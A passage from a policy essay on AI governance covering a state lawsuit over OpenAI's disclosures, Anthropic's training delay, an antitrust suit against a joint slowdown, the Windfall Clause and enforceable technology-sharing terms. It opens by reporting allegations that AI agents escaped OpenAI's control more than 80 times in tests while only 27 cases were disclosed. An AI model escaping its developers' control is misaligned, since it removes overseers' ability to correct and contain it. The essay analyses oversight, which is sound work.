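The most useful allegation for anyone designing safeguards is that OpenAI told the public about only 27 of the more than 80 times its agents escaped its control during tests. The complaint, as Xinhua summarises it, alleges that OpenAI admitted the higher figure to investigators. If that is correct, voluntary reporting revealed about a third of the cases at most, and finding the rest took an official with the power to demand documents. OpenAI may have had defensible reasons for leaving some out, for example that they were minor, but the court has not yet heard them.

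The state's suit accuses both OpenAI's business and the nonprofit Foundation that is supposed to oversee it, which is awkward for anyone who relies on the Foundation as a check.

Bonta wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company that investors value at $852 billion. The court could instead count, for example, the people OpenAI had misled, and a million violations would cost each defendant $2.5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices and change how it works, which could matter far more than the fines.

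A bigger weakness is that lawsuits are slow. OpenAI announced the attack on July 21, and the state filed its suit almost four months later. That is quick for a legal case, but during an intelligence explosion, AI might make years of progress in that time. If a court can only punish an abuse afterwards, the defendant may have become much more powerful by then. Developers should therefore need permission before taking the most dangerous steps.

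Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as arguing that companies should still be open to lawsuits for carelessness even if they obey an AI law, and that states should mostly be free to pass stricter rules than Congress. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability is not enough on its own. That seems right, since a company cannot compensate people for a permanent loss of political power, and the victims might no longer have a court to sue in.

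### A six-week delay and the antitrust suit

In the same November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. He called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

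The AI Futures Project's model suggests a much smaller effect. Lifland reports that the pause postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the six weeks, although he thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. Anthropic is continuing its other research and can presumably use the results when training resumes. The estimate does not measure the improvement in security, which could be valuable even if the pause caused no delay.

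Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to make later models more capable. Lifland thinks this would matter more if the company kept it up, and estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei suggests that the law should at first require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five.

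The pause is evidence that a leading company will sometimes give something up for safety. Investors did not seem to mind, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though one day's price can have many causes. But Anthropic set the standard and will also decide whether it has met it, so this limit depends entirely on the company's goodwill.

A joint pause would do more, because no company would fall behind its competitors. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support international work on ways to control the pace of AI development. In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI publicly agreed.

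Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued the companies. They argue that antitrust law forbids rivals from agreeing to make slower progress, because this reduces the value of what customers pay for. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, explains that they do not object if a company slows down on its own. If they are right about the law, a company may slow down alone and lose ground to its rivals, but the companies may not remove that competitive pressure by agreeing to slow down together.

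The plaintiffs still have a point about control. Their lead lawyer objects to leaving safety to "private self-serving agreements" between very powerful companies. Four firms that could jointly decide how fast AI develops might also agree on prices, or on keeping newcomers out. Amodei has asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, while OpenAI's Sam Altman thinks the work can begin without one. A waiver would answer much of the objection if it covered only safety, expired after a fixed time and required the companies to publish their agreements. But the government may not want to help. President Trump has rejected calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

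### The Windfall Clause

Limits can also apply to what the owner gains. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed that AI companies sign a contract to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Companies might agree because the promise costs almost nothing while such profits are unlikely, and it could improve their reputation with the public and their staff.

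The proposal measures profits against the output of the whole world. In one illustrative version, a company gives nothing on profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the part between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. World output is now about $120 trillion a year, so a company would owe nothing until its yearly profit passed $120 billion. With a profit of $2 trillion, it would owe about $171 billion:

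0.01 × ($1,200bn − $120bn) + 0.20 × ($2,000bn − $1,200bn) = $170.8bn

That would pay for a lot of carbon removal. But a company could keep its reported profit low by spending its income on more data centres, or move the profit to a subsidiary that had not signed. The clause also transfers money without changing who controls the AI, so a country might receive a generous payment every year from an owner it could neither question nor remove. The clause is useful against inequality and could support the other safeguards if some of the money paid for independent auditors, but it cannot replace those safeguards.

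### Turning a promise into terms

If the advocates of a climate project promised only to share its climate technology with all countries, nobody could prove a breach. The owner could publish a summary, withhold the useful details as a security risk, and keep offering to share the rest later. The following terms would give a court or an auditor something to check. The numbers are examples that negotiators could change.

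1. **What the project shares.** It hands over every design, material, process and piece of software that its AI helped to develop for electricity, storage, industry, farming or carbon removal. Each package includes test data, manufacturing instructions and a free, permanent licence to any patents.
2. **Who receives it.** Every member state of the United Nations may use and copy the package, as may its companies and universities. The owner may not attach political conditions.
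3. **When it arrives.** The project deposits the package with independent custodians in three countries within 30 days of the first successful test. The custodians release it after 180 days, or on the first day of commercial sale if that comes sooner.
4. **Who verifies it.** The recipient countries choose an auditor, whom the project pays from a fund that it sets up in advance. The auditor can inspect the AI's work records, and an outside laboratory tries to reproduce selected results from the package alone.
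5. **What follows a breach.** The custodians release whatever they hold at once. Any recipient country can take the project to international arbitration, and a bond held by a bank pays the penalty.

The third term does the most to reduce reliance on the owner's goodwill, because once the custodians have a design, the owner cannot withdraw it after a quarrel. A promise to provide an AI service would be much weaker, since the owner could switch the service off.

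Before it can deposit a design, the project has to admit that the design exists. If it hides a share *h* of its results and the auditor checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*

If the project hides 5% of its results, an auditor who makes 60 checks has about a 95% chance of finding a hidden one. If it hides only the best of 1,000 results, the chance falls to 6%. The auditor should therefore also look for new patents, factories and products that the deposits do not explain. The work records must also account for all the project's computing power, or the owner could do the valuable research on machines the auditor never sees. The disclosures that Larsen and Dean propose would help with this.

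The penalty has to be larger when cheating is harder to detect. If hiding a design is worth $10 billion to the owner and the auditor has a 50% chance of discovering it, the owner gains on average by cheating if the penalty is below $20 billion. The bond should be large enough to cover the penalty, because collecting a fine from a company or government with superintelligence might be difficult.

The packages should exclude some technology, such as processes that could also make weapons and equipment for solar geoengineering. Giving that equipment to every country would let many more of them cool the planet without anyone else's consent. The owner will be tempted to stretch these exceptions, so a panel that the recipients help to choose should decide what to withhold, within perhaps 60 days, and publish a list of everything it withholds.

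The host government also has to sign the contract. Otherwise, an export control could stop the project from meeting its obligations by making the next deposit illegal. If the government insists on excluding certain countries, the contract should name them, and the advocates should stop saying "all countries".

People can test the promise before anyone builds a superintelligence. Frontier developers already have AI that proposes new materials and improves power grid management. The project could deposit one such result under these terms in its first year, and a laboratory in a country with no stake in the project could try to reproduce it.
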